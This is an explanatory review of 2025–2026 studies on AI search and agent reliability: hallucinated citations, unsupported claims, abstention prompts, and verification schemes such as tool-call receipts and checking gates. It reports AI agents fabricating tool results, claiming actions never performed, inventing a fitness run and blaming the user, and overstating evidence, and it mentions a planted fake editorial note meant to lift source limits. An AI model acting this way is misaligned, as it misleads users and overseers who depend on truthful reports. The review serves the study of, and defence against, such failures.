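AI search tools mostly cite web pages, and no index lists every web page. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, therefore used two tests instead of an index. Their software first requested each page and counted the link as dead if the server did not respond or returned any error except "access refused", which many publishers send to any automated visitor. It then looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classified a dead link as hallucinated if the archive had no copy to show that the page had once existed.

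They applied this to ten systems' answers to 100 research questions. Eight of the systems were models with search, and two were deep research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports. The table shows five of the ten.

| System | Links | Dead | Dead with no archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
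| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

Across all ten, 5.4% to 18.5% of links were dead and 3.0% to 13.3% had no archived copy. The share of dead links that had once worked suggests different causes. About two-thirds of OpenAI Deep Research's dead links had once worked, which fits a system that finds real pages through an out-of-date index. None of GPT-4o's dead links had ever worked, which fits a model that makes up addresses.

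Rao and colleagues call their hallucination rates lower bounds, but gaps in the archive inflate the rates, because a real page that the archive never saved counts as hallucinated. Their finding that research agents invent more links than ordinary search models (10.7% against 4.8%) depends heavily on Gemini, which supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than most of the search models.

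### What happened when agents could check their links

In a second experiment, Rao and colleagues gave three models a link checker to use while answering 435 questions written by experts. The checker labels a link as live, dead, likely hallucinated or unknown, and the model can then revise its answer and check again.

The paper gives two conflicting sets of results for the final answers. The table shows the headline figures beside the sum of the "dead" and "likely hallucinated" labels in the detailed breakdown.

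| Model | Bad links before | After, headline | After, breakdown | Unknown after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 10.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 2.4% | 19.7% |

For GPT-5.1, the headline figure equals the share of links labeled "dead" and seems to leave out the 1.8% labeled "likely hallucinated". Bad links still fell by more than four-fifths for every model on either set of figures. Some of that drop may come from a change in which links were counted. The "before" figures appear to come from an earlier run in which the researchers collected links from the search tools' records, which can include pages that the answer never cited. GPT-5.1 averaged 46 links per question in that run and 11 with the checker.

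The unknown links are a larger gap than the remaining bad ones. Rao and colleagues opened 600 unknown links from the earlier run in an ordinary browser. Of these, 32% loaded, 11% were dead and 57% led to a paywall or another block. They count the blocked pages as not dead, but an invented address on a publisher's site could produce the same block as a real one.

The link checker was also only advisory. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, kept proposing links that the checker had already flagged, and 48 hallucinated links remained after as many as 14 rounds of correction. A hard gate would have kept those links out of the final answers.

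An agent can respond to a bad link by finding a page that supports the claim, substituting a working page that doesn't, deleting the link but keeping the claim, deleting both, or telling the reader that it found no source. All of these remove the bad link, but only the last is abstention. Rao and colleagues did not report how often each happened or test whether the pages behind the remaining links supported the claims. Their experiment therefore shows that agents can remove bad links, but not that they became more honest about missing evidence.

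### Working links to pages that don't support the claim

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) measured separately whether a cited page exists and whether it supports the claim. Fourteen models searched the web and wrote cited reports on 130 research questions. A program paired each claim with its citation, fetched the page and recorded whether the link worked. Another model then judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the specific facts. A claim failed the support test if the page contradicted it, did not contain it, or left the judging model uncertain.

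| Model | Link works | Relevant page | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Almost all of GPT-5.4's citations would have passed a link check, but the judge found support for fewer than half of its claims. A relevance check would also have missed the problem, since over 90% of the cited pages were on topic.

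The support scores may be too low. When several sentences precede a citation, the program applies the citation to all of them, although it may belong only to the last. Onweller and colleagues also calibrated the judge by reviewing just 50 to 100 of its decisions. These weaknesses affect the exact percentages more than the gap between the link and support scores, which is large for nearly every model.

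They then varied how many tool calls an agent could make before writing. More searching went with worse support.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6: facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average fall was 42 percentage points, while at least 92% of links worked at every setting. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models confuse facts when they have to combine too many sources, but they did not test this explanation. Deeper searches may also lead to more detailed claims, which are harder to support. Either way, an operator who monitored only links would not have noticed the decline.

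### Real papers, wrong claims

Jeong found a similar gap in *OpenBioRQ*, where agents could search ten biomedical databases. Three open-weight models (GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4) produced 4,863 citations, and only about 35, or 0.7%, led to no record. A model judge then compared the title and abstract of each real source with the claim. It rated 37.4% as supporting the claim, 46.7% as partly supporting it and 15.9% as not supporting it, which Jeong calls "wrong-paper" citations.

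In one example, a model wrote that a COVID-19 vaccine remained about 91% effective against symptomatic disease. The figure was roughly right and the model named the right trial, but the identifier it gave led to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. A support check should block this citation, but the model should then correct the identifier and keep the claim.

The 15.9% wrong-paper rate came from using GLM-5.1 as the judge; with Claude Opus 4.7, the rate was 10.6%. Jeong also had a person without medical training read 50 citations, chosen to include many that the judges had rejected or disagreed about. The person rejected 6, while GLM-5.1 rejected 18 and Opus rejected 11. The models may have been too strict, or the reader may have accepted papers that were merely on the right topic. Only medical experts could settle this, and Jeong leaves that test for later.

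A real source may not support the claim it is cited for. Jeong also used a language model to write reference answers for the benchmark. Nearly all the papers cited in those answers exist, but about 74% did not support the claim, and a second judge found almost the same rate in a sample. Jeong therefore did not use the answers' citations for grading.

*OpenBioRQ* is also useful for studying abstention, because none of its questions has a settled answer. An honest agent should search, report what it found and say what remains unknown. Jeong counted how often the agents didn't attempt an answer and how often they made no tool calls.

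| Model | No attempt, main set | No attempt, harder set | No tool calls, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 26.2% | 69.1% | 65.3% |
| Qwen3.6 | 19.5% | 26.3% | 22.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 0.8% | 62.3% | 62.3% |

On the harder questions, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4 usually gave up or answered from memory without searching. Jeong calls this "collapse." It is a poor form of abstention because an agent that hasn't searched can't establish whether the evidence is missing.

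The agents also rarely identified what was unknown. Jeong's grading checklists include specific uncertainties that a good answer should acknowledge. On the hardest questions, GLM-5.1 earned only 5.5% of the available credit for this with its tools and 7.5% without them. Jeong selected those questions because all three models had failed them, so low scores are expected. Still, the scores show that a model can decline often while explaining very little about what is unknown. No gate was involved, so these results describe the agents' behavior before a gate is added.

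### How far to trust the judge

Support checks have error rates too, and Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues offer a way to estimate them in *DeepTRACE*. In August 2025, they put 303 questions to public AI search and research tools. For each statement in an answer, they recorded which sources it cited and which sources a model judge found to support it. Citation accuracy is the share of citations that the judge found to support the statement citing them. It ranged from 31% for GPT-5 with ordinary web search to 79% for GPT-5's deep research mode.

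The second grid also shows whether a badly cited claim has support elsewhere among the listed sources. For Perplexity's search tool, 51% of citations were inaccurate, but only 32% of relevant statements had no support in any listed source. If another listed source supports the claim, a gate could have the system cite that source instead. If none does, the system should search again, drop the claim or say that it found no support.

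To test the judge, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues had two people label 100 pairs of statements and sources. The correlation between the judge's labels and theirs was 0.62. If supported and unsupported pairs were equally common in both sets of labels, the judge would have agreed with them on 81% of pairs.

Suppose, for illustration, that the people were always right and the judge was wrong about 19% of supported pairs and 19% of unsupported ones. A system whose citations were 95% sound would then score

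$$0.95 \times 0.81 + 0.05 \times 0.19 \approx 0.78,$$

or 78%. A low support score can therefore partly reflect the judge. Used as a gate, this judge would block 19% of sound claims and pass 19% of unsupported ones, which is a worse false-alarm rate than *CiteAudit* had for existence.

The judge must also be able to read the source. *DeepTRACE* could not retrieve about 15% of the pages and left them out of its support scores, but a gate has to either block or pass each claim. If it blocks claims whose sources it can't read, it will reject much paywalled research. If it passes them, an agent can avoid the check by citing pages that the gate can't open. Rao and colleagues describe a benchmark of miscited papers on which a checker was almost perfect when it could read the source but fell to between 66% and 80% when the paper was paywalled.

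### Do errors move or only remain?

An enforced existence check can remove most invented titles, false identifiers and dead links, but it misses real sources attached to the wrong claim, claims that go beyond their source, and fakes that an index lists by mistake. As invented sources become rarer, these errors make up a larger share of those that remain, even if they haven't become more common.

An agent can also move an error by replacing an invented source with a real one that doesn't support the claim. In a hypothetical draft with 100 citations, 10 are invented, 15 are real but don't support the claim, and 75 are sound. The existence check catches all 10 invented ones.

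| What happens to the 10 invented citations | Citations delivered | Real but unsupportive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because there is no check | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| The system withholds them with their claims | 90 | 15 | 16.7% |
| The agent finds supportive sources | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| The agent substitutes irrelevant real sources | 100 | 25 | 25% |

In the second row, the share of unsupportive citations rises without any new errors. In the last row, every invented citation has become a support error, which the existence check can't detect. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to look at the number of errors as well as the percentages, and check what replaced each rejected citation.

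The available studies show that support errors remain, but not that existence checks create more of them. Onweller and colleagues found that support fell with deeper search, but nearly all links already worked, so few bad links could have turned into support errors. In *OpenBioRQ*, GLM-5.1 invented the most identifiers and also had the highest wrong-paper rate, at 57% of its 97 real citations. If models swapped invented sources for irrelevant ones, those that invented fewer identifiers would be more likely to have higher wrong-paper rates, though three models are too few to establish a rule.

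Neither study compared the same agent with and without an existence gate. Rao and colleagues came closest by giving agents a link checker, but they didn't judge whether the new links supported the claims. Agents could well replace broken links with working pages that don't support the claims, since any working page passes a link check, and a lawyer made a similar repair in the corrected brief in *Leiske*. No one has yet measured how often agents do this.

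## Does confining a writer to supplied evidence make it admit gaps?

Citation checkers work on a finished draft. Another approach is to give the model a fixed set of sources before it writes, forbid all others, and tell it what to write when those sources lack the evidence it needs. In the most direct test of this approach, two models fabricated no citations and marked nearly every gap. But their instructions both banned outside sources and offered a placeholder for missing evidence, and related experiments suggest that the placeholder mattered at least as much as the ban.

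In *Paper Pilot*, Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026) propose a system for writing scientific papers with AI in which a human author must approve each stage. They call their drafting rules a gate, but the experiments tested only a condensed version, included as a rule in the prompt.

### Four papers for six subtopics

The task was to write about 600 words of "related work", the part of a paper that discusses earlier research. Each of three scenarios supplied four real arXiv papers and named six subtopics, but none of the papers supported the last two subtopics. The prompt still required at least one citation for every subtopic, so a writer that kept to the supplied papers could not honestly satisfy it. This makes the test harder than Naboulsi's, where the prompt that invited uncertainty had dropped the request for citations.

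In one condition, the prompt asked for polished, well-cited prose, let the model draw on any literature it knew, and required an arXiv identifier with every citation. In the other, the model had to follow these rules:

- Cite only the supplied papers, even if certain that another one exists.
- Never invent a citation or a finding, or recall one from memory.
- Where the papers do not support a subtopic, insert a marker that begins "TBD" and describes the missing evidence.
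- Copy citation details from the information supplied.
- Treat a draft with an outside citation as failing, and placeholders as acceptable.

GPT-4o-mini wrote ten drafts per scenario in each condition and GPT-5.2 wrote five, for a total of 90. A program looked up every identifier on arXiv. It counted a citation as fabricated if the identifier did not exist or belonged to a paper with a different author or year.

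| Model | Rules | Fabricated citations | Gaps marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 0 of 120 | 0 of 60 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Yes | 0 of 108 | 58 of 60 |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 34 of 135 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 0 of 60 | 30 of 30 |

Without the rules, GPT-4o-mini ignored the demand for citations and covered all 60 gaps with confident, uncited prose. GPT-5.2 tried to meet the demand but fabricated 34 citations, seven with identifiers that do not exist and 27 with identifiers that belong to other papers. Another 41 citations were to real papers outside the supplied set. The remaining 60 citations average four per draft, so GPT-5.2 probably cited every supplied paper each time and added about five more from memory. Of those additions, 45% were fabricated.

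Only the GPT-5.2 results show that the rules reduced fabrication, since GPT-4o-mini had fabricated nothing without them. Even then, the count of zero fabrications mostly shows that the model followed the rules, because a model that cites only four papers, with their details in front of it, has little opportunity to get a citation wrong. The program did not check whether those papers supported what the drafts said about them.

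The comparison of marked gaps is uneven. Without the rules, the models could use any literature they knew, so a subtopic missing from the four papers was not necessarily a gap, and some of GPT-5.2's 41 outside papers may have properly supported such a subtopic. The scoring sorted each unsupported subtopic into three groups: marked with a placeholder, given an unsupported citation, or covered in uncited prose. Only the models working under the rules were told about the placeholder, and a plain sentence admitting that the papers did not cover the subtopic would apparently have counted as uncited prose.

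The 90 drafts are also less evidence than their number suggests, because they covered only six different gaps and each model was tested on the same ones repeatedly. Jha and colleagues give an upper limit of 6% for GPT-5.2's fabrication rate under the rules, but their calculation treats every citation as independent.

### Missing numbers and polished paragraphs

Jha and colleagues ran two more tests, which they call preliminary, on invented data. In one, the task was to write a results section reporting five findings from a supplied table, such as one comparing flood-mapping models. The table lacked the figures for two of the findings, such as a p-value or the computing time.

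Without the rules, GPT-4o-mini invented a number for all 60 missing figures and GPT-5.2 for 22 of 30. With the rules, GPT-4o-mini still invented 16 and marked the other 44, while GPT-5.2 marked all 30. The scoring in this test had a category for honest disclaimers in ordinary words, which the citation test could not have detected. By elimination, GPT-5.2 must have written such disclaimers for the other eight figures when it had no rules, so it sometimes admitted a gap without using a placeholder.

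The other test gave the models a cautious paragraph that an author had supposedly approved and asked them to make it more compelling for a top journal. A revision counted as drifting if it added an unsupported number, added a superlative or similar promotional word, or removed a hedge. All 45 revisions drifted without the rules. With them, 19 of GPT-4o-mini's 30 revisions still drifted (63%), as did 9 of GPT-5.2's 15 (60%). Under the rules, the models stopped adding superlatives but kept deleting hedges.

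One explanation is that placeholders mark missing items, such as citations or numbers, and an overstated sentence isn't missing anything. The prompt that Jha and colleagues print also has no rule about cautious wording. The measure is strict too, because deleting one redundant "may" counts as drift. Still, a model that marks every missing source may overstate the evidence it has.

### When the user will not accept a gap

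Editors often want writers to fill the gaps they leave. Jha and colleagues tested the effect of such a request by adding a second turn, in which the user told the model that the editor would not accept its placeholders and wanted a real citation in place of each.

GPT-4o-mini failed to abstain on 26 of 36 gaps (72%), and GPT-5.2 on 2 of 24 (8%). GPT-5.2 mostly abstained fully, replying that it could not cite anything outside the supplied papers and asking the user for at least one paper on each missing subtopic. Both models ignored a fake editorial note, planted among the supplied papers, that lifted this restriction.

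The test counted any citation from outside the supplied set as a breach, even if the paper was real. GPT-4o-mini committed 26 breaches but fabricated only four citations, so at least 22 of the breaches used only real papers. These may still have met the user's request for a real and relevant paper, but whether the papers were relevant is unknown.

The 8% figure for GPT-5.2 also depends on one wording of the demand. De and Pavuluri (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, show how much wording can matter. They used recordings of people reading neutral sentences aloud with one hand in cold or warm water. Seven models saw only the transcripts, which contain no information about pain, and had to rate the speaker's pain from 1 to 10 or abstain. Asked normally, GPT-5.2 abstained every time and GPT-4o-mini 99% of the time.

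De and Pavuluri then told the models, in three different wordings, that a doctor needed a number at once. GPT-5.2's abstention rate ranged from 18% to 100% depending on the wording, and GPT-4o-mini's from 14% to 92%. Their averages were almost the same, at 57% and 59%, but the models differed more in confidence. GPT-5.2 usually attached low confidence to any number it gave, which a reader looking only at the number would miss. It gave a confident number in only 1% of trials, against 15% for GPT-4o-mini.

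### Was it the ban or the placeholder?

The rules in *Paper Pilot* restricted the sources, prohibited invention, provided a way to mark a gap, and included an assurance that a marked gap would be acceptable. Because they introduced these changes together, separating their effects would require an experiment with at least four conditions, all using the same papers and the same demand for citations.

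| | No placeholder | Placeholder offered and accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **Any source allowed** | Tested | Not tested |
| **Outside and invented sources banned** | Not tested | Tested |

If the ban matters most, a model given only the ban should stop fabricating, though it might then write uncited prose or cite a supplied paper for a claim it doesn't support. If permission to admit gaps matters most, the placeholder alone should be enough to stop fabrication. The scoring would have to recognize an admitted gap in any wording. Nobody seems to have tested the ban alone or the placeholder alone on a drafting task, but three studies tested similar conditions on other tasks.

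Sanaei and Rajabzadeh (2025), in *Depth and Autonomy*, tested the effect of permitting a model to report no evidence, without adding a prohibition. They asked GPT-5 for evidence that a seventh-century letter of political advice advocated a two-chamber legislature, which it does not. When asked for 1 to 10 pieces of evidence, the model gave an average of 7.36. When asked for 0 to 10, it still gave an average of 5.26, although zero was a valid answer. Adding one sentence that allowed the model to answer "There is no evidence for that!" cut these averages to 0.16 and 0, respectively. With that sentence, the model listed no evidence in 99 of 100 runs.

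So permission can work without any prohibition, but apparently only if it is explicit. However, the sentence granting it may have hinted at the right answer. The experiment used only one impossible task, so it cannot show whether the same sentence would make a model overlook evidence that does exist.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, compared asking a model to check a tool's result with also giving it a way to report failure. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up a value, such as an account balance, with a tool that always returned something unusable. They counted a response as dishonest if it stated a value anyway or gave a false reason for declining. The model was dishonest in 14.1% of 688 cases when told to base its answer on the tool's result. Adding an instruction to verify the result cut this to 6.5%, and replacing the original instruction with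 one to verify cut it to 4.5%. The rate fell to 0.9% when the prompt instead required a line reading either OK or FAILED before the answer.

Sethi and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on whether the prompt names a state the model can report instead of answering. Their result fits that conclusion, but the successful instruction also listed what counts as a failure, including empty results and unreadable text, and that list alone may have helped. Because the tool never worked, they could not measure how often the model would report failure when it had a good result.

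*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) varied whether the answer format let models report missing evidence. Thirteen models received a social media post with 12,400 likes but no text from any reply, and had to describe how people were reacting. They answered in free text, in a form that accepted "insufficient evidence", or in a form whose required fields did not accept it. The table shows how often the models invented a reaction.

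| Model | Free text | Form with a way out | Form without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 was almost perfectly honest when the form let it admit a gap, but not when the form had no such option. Haiku scored 0% on the form without that option because it refused to fill it in, which would break any software waiting for the data. For the open-weight models, having the option was mostly not enough. When Usman used software to restrict five of them to valid entries, including "insufficient evidence", none ever chose an entry that admitted a gap in a field that mattered.

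Usman also added an instruction not to infer how people felt and to say when there was no data. This cut fabrication from 39% to 4% in free text. When the output had required fields, the instruction had no effect on four of six models, including GPT-5.5, though each model had only ten trials. This suggests that a prohibition can fail when the format requires an answer. *Paper Pilot* required a citation for every subtopic, which is similar to a required field, so a ban without a placeholder might have worked less well there too.

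De and Pavuluri found similar results. Six of their seven models abstained at least 97% of the time whether or not the prompt told them abstaining was acceptable. The exception was the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose abstention rate fell from 91% to 58% without that statement. But every prompt asked for an answer with a field for abstaining, so the models always had an explicit way to abstain.

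### What enforcement would add

Software could easily enforce the source restriction by comparing every identifier in a draft with the four allowed ones. This hard gate would have blocked all of GPT-5.2's fabricated citations. It would also have blocked the breaches that occurred under user pressure, because arguing with it would not change the result. But it would have passed GPT-4o-mini's unsupported prose, which contained no citations. To block that prose, the gate would have to require either an allowed citation or a placeholder under every subtopic. Even then, a model could pass by citing an irrelevant paper from the allowed set.

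Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, compared a prompt rule, a gate and both together on 50 short questions. The prompt rule told the model to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. The gate combined three measures: whether repeated answers agreed ($A$), whether the answer survived a rewording of the question ($P$), and how much of its wording appeared in the supplied text ($C$). It blocked the answer if

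$$1-\frac{A+P+C}{3} > 0.55.$$

| Model | Neither | Prompt rule | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

The figures are the shares of questions on which the model hallucinated. The gate alone did worse than the prompt rule, mainly because, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, it missed 70% of the cases in which two sources disagreed. A model that picks one side can repeat the same answer consistently, in words that appear in the text, so the answer scores well on all three measures.

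The gate was more useful with the model that followed instructions least reliably. On another 100 questions with no supporting text, GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on 62 under the prompt rule, while the gate blocked all 100. That test favored the gate because $C$ is always zero when there is no text. All three models are old, and the gate replaced answers with the word "ABSTAIN" without explaining what was missing.

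### Blanks where evidence exists

In Hintsanen's test, the prompt rule led GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o each to decline to answer one of the ten questions that the supplied text answered. The gate blocked none of the ten.

Giving models an option to abstain can make them much less accurate. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added an "Unknown" option to true-or-false logic questions that all had a definite answer. Across three models, accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word such as "Cerulean" had a similar effect. The option made little difference on multiple-choice questions.

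Ling and colleagues removed the option to abstain and repeated the questions on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66% right, and the researchers conclude that they could answer and had abstained because of the prompt. But random guessing would get half of these questions right. If the models either knew an answer or guessed at random, they knew about a third of the answers, so many of the abstentions may have been reasonable.

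Inviting models to abstain does not always do this much harm. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), stronger hints that a math problem might be unsolvable made models abstain more on unsolvable problems, while abstention on solvable ones stayed low. The hints mainly changed what the models reported and had less effect on their internal representation of whether a problem could be solved.

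Jha and colleagues do not report how often their models put placeholders in the four subtopics that the supplied papers did support. GPT-4o-mini's citations of those papers fell from 120 to 108 under the rules, so some of its placeholders may have been unnecessary. They also did not measure the quality of the text or how much work the placeholders left for the author. They have released every draft, so anyone could count the unnecessary placeholders without running the models again.

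## Can records of tool calls stop an agent from inventing results?

Jha and colleagues gave their writers an approved set of sources in advance. This isn't possible for an agent that uses tools, because it collects its evidence as it works. But the software that runs the agent can record every tool call and check the agent's answer against those records. This check exposes invented calls and many misreported results. It does not help when a tool returns wrong or incomplete data, and it rarely requires the agent to say that it has no result.

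### How agents come to report results they never got

Agents sometimes say they searched, ran or read something when the call failed, returned something else or never happened. In May 2026, Google's paid AI health coach reported an 8.4 km run that had not taken place and then blamed the user for the missing data, according to the OECD's *Google AI Health Coach Fabricates Fitness Data, Undermining Trust* (2026). The user could not have told from the reply whether the coach had looked for the run without finding it or had never looked.

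Records of real tool calls can also contain invented results. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), a benchmark of 200 tasks, describes an agent that responds to a failed download by making up the file's contents, saving them and reporting success. If a later step opens that file, the record will list the made-up contents as the result of a real call.

The forum post *Qwen3 Fabricates Tool Results and Ignores Safety Contracts* describes 148 experiments on five models. Qwen3 did badly on a test of whether models claim to have used tools they never called, while the Llama models and Kimi K2 passed.

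Whether an agent invents a result depends a lot on whether the tool reports an error. In Sethi and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash never responded dishonestly when the tool returned an error status and the prompt told it to rely on the tool's result. When the tool reported success but returned nothing usable, the share of dishonest responses ranged from 3.5% when the tool's reply broke off before the value to 45.3% when "[REDACTED]" replaced the value.

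In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) found a similar pattern in four other models working with real files, databases and a local web server. The researchers made tools fail in nine ways across 30 tasks and 2,100 runs. The agents stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact in 17.3% of runs. The rate ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows four of the nine faults.

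| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data, no error shown | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Garbled output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a file. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. Incomplete replies caused far more trouble here than in Sethi and colleagues' test, probably because the replies in that test visibly lacked the requested value, while the ones here contained plausible numbers.

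Kaynar and colleagues then kept the fault in the same place and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data and in 16.0% when it returned an explicit refusal. Correct answers rose from 42.0% to 60.5%. Every task had an alternative route, and agents that knew one source was unavailable presumably looked for another. Software could therefore reduce fabrication by turning bad results into explicit errors before the model reads them, as Sethi and colleagues suggest, but only if the software can recognize bad results.

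### A signed record of every call

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, proposes NabaOS, a system that gives each tool call a signed record, or receipt. The alternative, a zero-knowledge proof, can show that a particular model produced an answer, but it takes minutes to compute and does not show that the answer is true.

Receipts rely on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data that changes if the data changes. The process has six steps:

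1. The model requests a tool call, and the runtime, the software around the model, makes the call.
2. The runtime hashes the input and the raw output.
3. It creates a record with both hashes, the tool's name, the time, the number of results and a few facts from the output, such as a sender's name.
4. It signs the record with a secret key that the model cannot read.
5. The model receives the output and the record's identifier, then writes an answer. It tags each claim with the type of evidence behind it and the record it relies on.
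6. A program looks up each record, checks the signature and compares the claim with the stored values.

With $K$ for the secret key and $h$ for a hash, the signature is

$$s = \mathrm{HMAC}_K(\text{identifier},\ \text{tool},\ h_{\text{input}},\ h_{\text{output}},\ \text{time}).$$

HMAC is a standard function that produces a hash only someone with the key can compute, so a model without the key cannot forge a record of a tool call that never happened.

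Basu states that changing the number of results would invalidate the signature, but the formula for it includes neither that number nor the extracted facts. The model still cannot change them, because it has no access to the stored record. But someone who could edit the records could change the number of results from 3 to 5 without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole record would make such edits detectable.

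Suppose a user asks for messages from Alice. The runtime searches the mailbox, gets three emails and signs a record with a result count of 3. The agent then reports that Alice sent five. The program finds the record, confirms the signature, compares 5 with 3 and flags the claim. In standard mode, the user receives the answer with a warning, but in a stricter mode, which Basu calls "paranoid" and suggests for uses such as financial trading, the system blocks the response.

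The same record would contradict a claim that Alice sent nothing. It is much less useful for checking "Alice seems worried about the deadline". The model should tag that claim as an inference, and the program then checks only that emails from Alice exist. Models supplied the tags in about 85% to 92% of responses, and the system labels responses without them as ungrounded.

### How well the records worked

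Basu tested the system on 1,800 invented exchanges in English, Hindi, Mandarin and Spanish. Basu left 600 of them clean and inserted an error into each of the other 1,200, with 200 examples of each of six error types.

| Inserted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| Tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| False claim that nothing was found | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact from a real result | 89.1% |
| Wrong number of results | 87.6% |
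| Inference presented as a tool's output | 82.3% |
| Web source the agent never opened | 78.4% |

The system raised false alarms on 4% of the clean exchanges and added about 12 milliseconds per response. Asking a model the same question twice and flagging differences caught only 45% of the errors, with 12% false alarms and a delay of three to five seconds.

Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the rates for the six types average about 87%. The two figures should match because the types were equally common.

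The test also favors the checker, because Basu created the invented calls by inserting record identifiers that did not exist, and the program works by looking up identifiers. A real agent might write "I checked your calendar" and cite no record. Even so, the program missed about 6% of the invented calls. The lookup should catch any nonexistent identifier, so the program probably overlooked some claims before it reached that step.

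### Checking the agent's closing words

*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) checks the agent's finished prose, so it doesn't need tags. It works with tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. A separate program sits between the agent and its tools, passes each call along and signs a record of the result. The program distinguishes calls that succeeded, returned an error, crashed midway or never ran because the tool rejected the request.

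When the agent finishes, a small language model picks out sentences that claim a completed action, such as deleting a file. Code then looks for a successful call of the right kind with the same target. If it finds none, it marks the sentence as invalid and supplies a retry prompt for the agent. The code also blocks unsigned statements from entering the agent's long-term memory, where the agent could later treat an invented result as an established fact. In Maxwell's test, the code blocked all 100 unauthorized entries.

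Maxwell tried the prose check on 60 answers from two open-weight models whose tools sometimes failed. The check caught 25 of the 26 false claims but also flagged 13 of the 34 sound answers (38%). Seven of the false alarms were honest reports that the agent had tried something and failed. The checker had split each sentence at the comma and treated the first half as a claim of success.

Maxwell accepts many false alarms because each causes only one retry, while a missed fabrication can corrupt later work. In these seven cases, however, the agent is prompted to revise an admission that a gate should encourage. The agent might reword it, remove it or replace it with a false claim that passes. Maxwell did not report what the agents wrote next.

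Much of the benefit came from the records. The same checker classified 77% of the 60 answers correctly with them and 58% without them. Mistral-NeMo-12B, a general-purpose model acting as judge with a list of the executed calls, classified 80% correctly. Maxwell's figures imply that it caught all 26 false claims and raised 12 false alarms. The three-point gap between the checker and the judge is too small to show that the judge is more accurate, and the judge took about eight times as long. The small gap suggests that the choice of checker mattered less than having a reliable record.

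### Tying a claim to its passage and run

A real record can be attached to the wrong claim. Suppose an agent looks up a fee on Monday in an old price list and on Friday in a new one. If someone attaches Friday's citation to Monday's answer, the cited passage and Monday's log are both real, so checking each separately doesn't reveal the mismatch.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, address this by hashing the connections as well as the items. Each receipt contains the claim and its position in the answer, the exact source passage, the sequence of events that led to the answer, and the version of the source. In simplified form, the combined hash is

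$$D = h(\text{events},\ \text{claim},\ \text{position},\ \text{passages},\ \text{version}).$$

A verifier rebuilds each part from the stored files and recomputes $D$. Moving the receipt to another claim or run changes at least one part, so the hashes no longer match.

The verifier detected 1,275 of 1,280 such substitutions. When Hu and colleagues attached receipts to the wrong claims, it detected 99.2% of the swaps. Checking a citation against a separate log with the same run number exposed only 22.7%. The verifier wrongly rejected about 0.3% of valid receipts. A mismatch invalidates the receipt, which helps an auditor find the problem, but an operator would need another rule to withhold or correct the answer.

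### Lists of permitted numbers and names

Gupta's VERITYGATE compares claims with the output of a credit-card optimizer tool. Software lists every name and number in the output, typically 80 to 110 numbers, and the model may declare only items on these lists. For example, the gate rejected a claim about 4% cash back on dining because 4 was not on the list.

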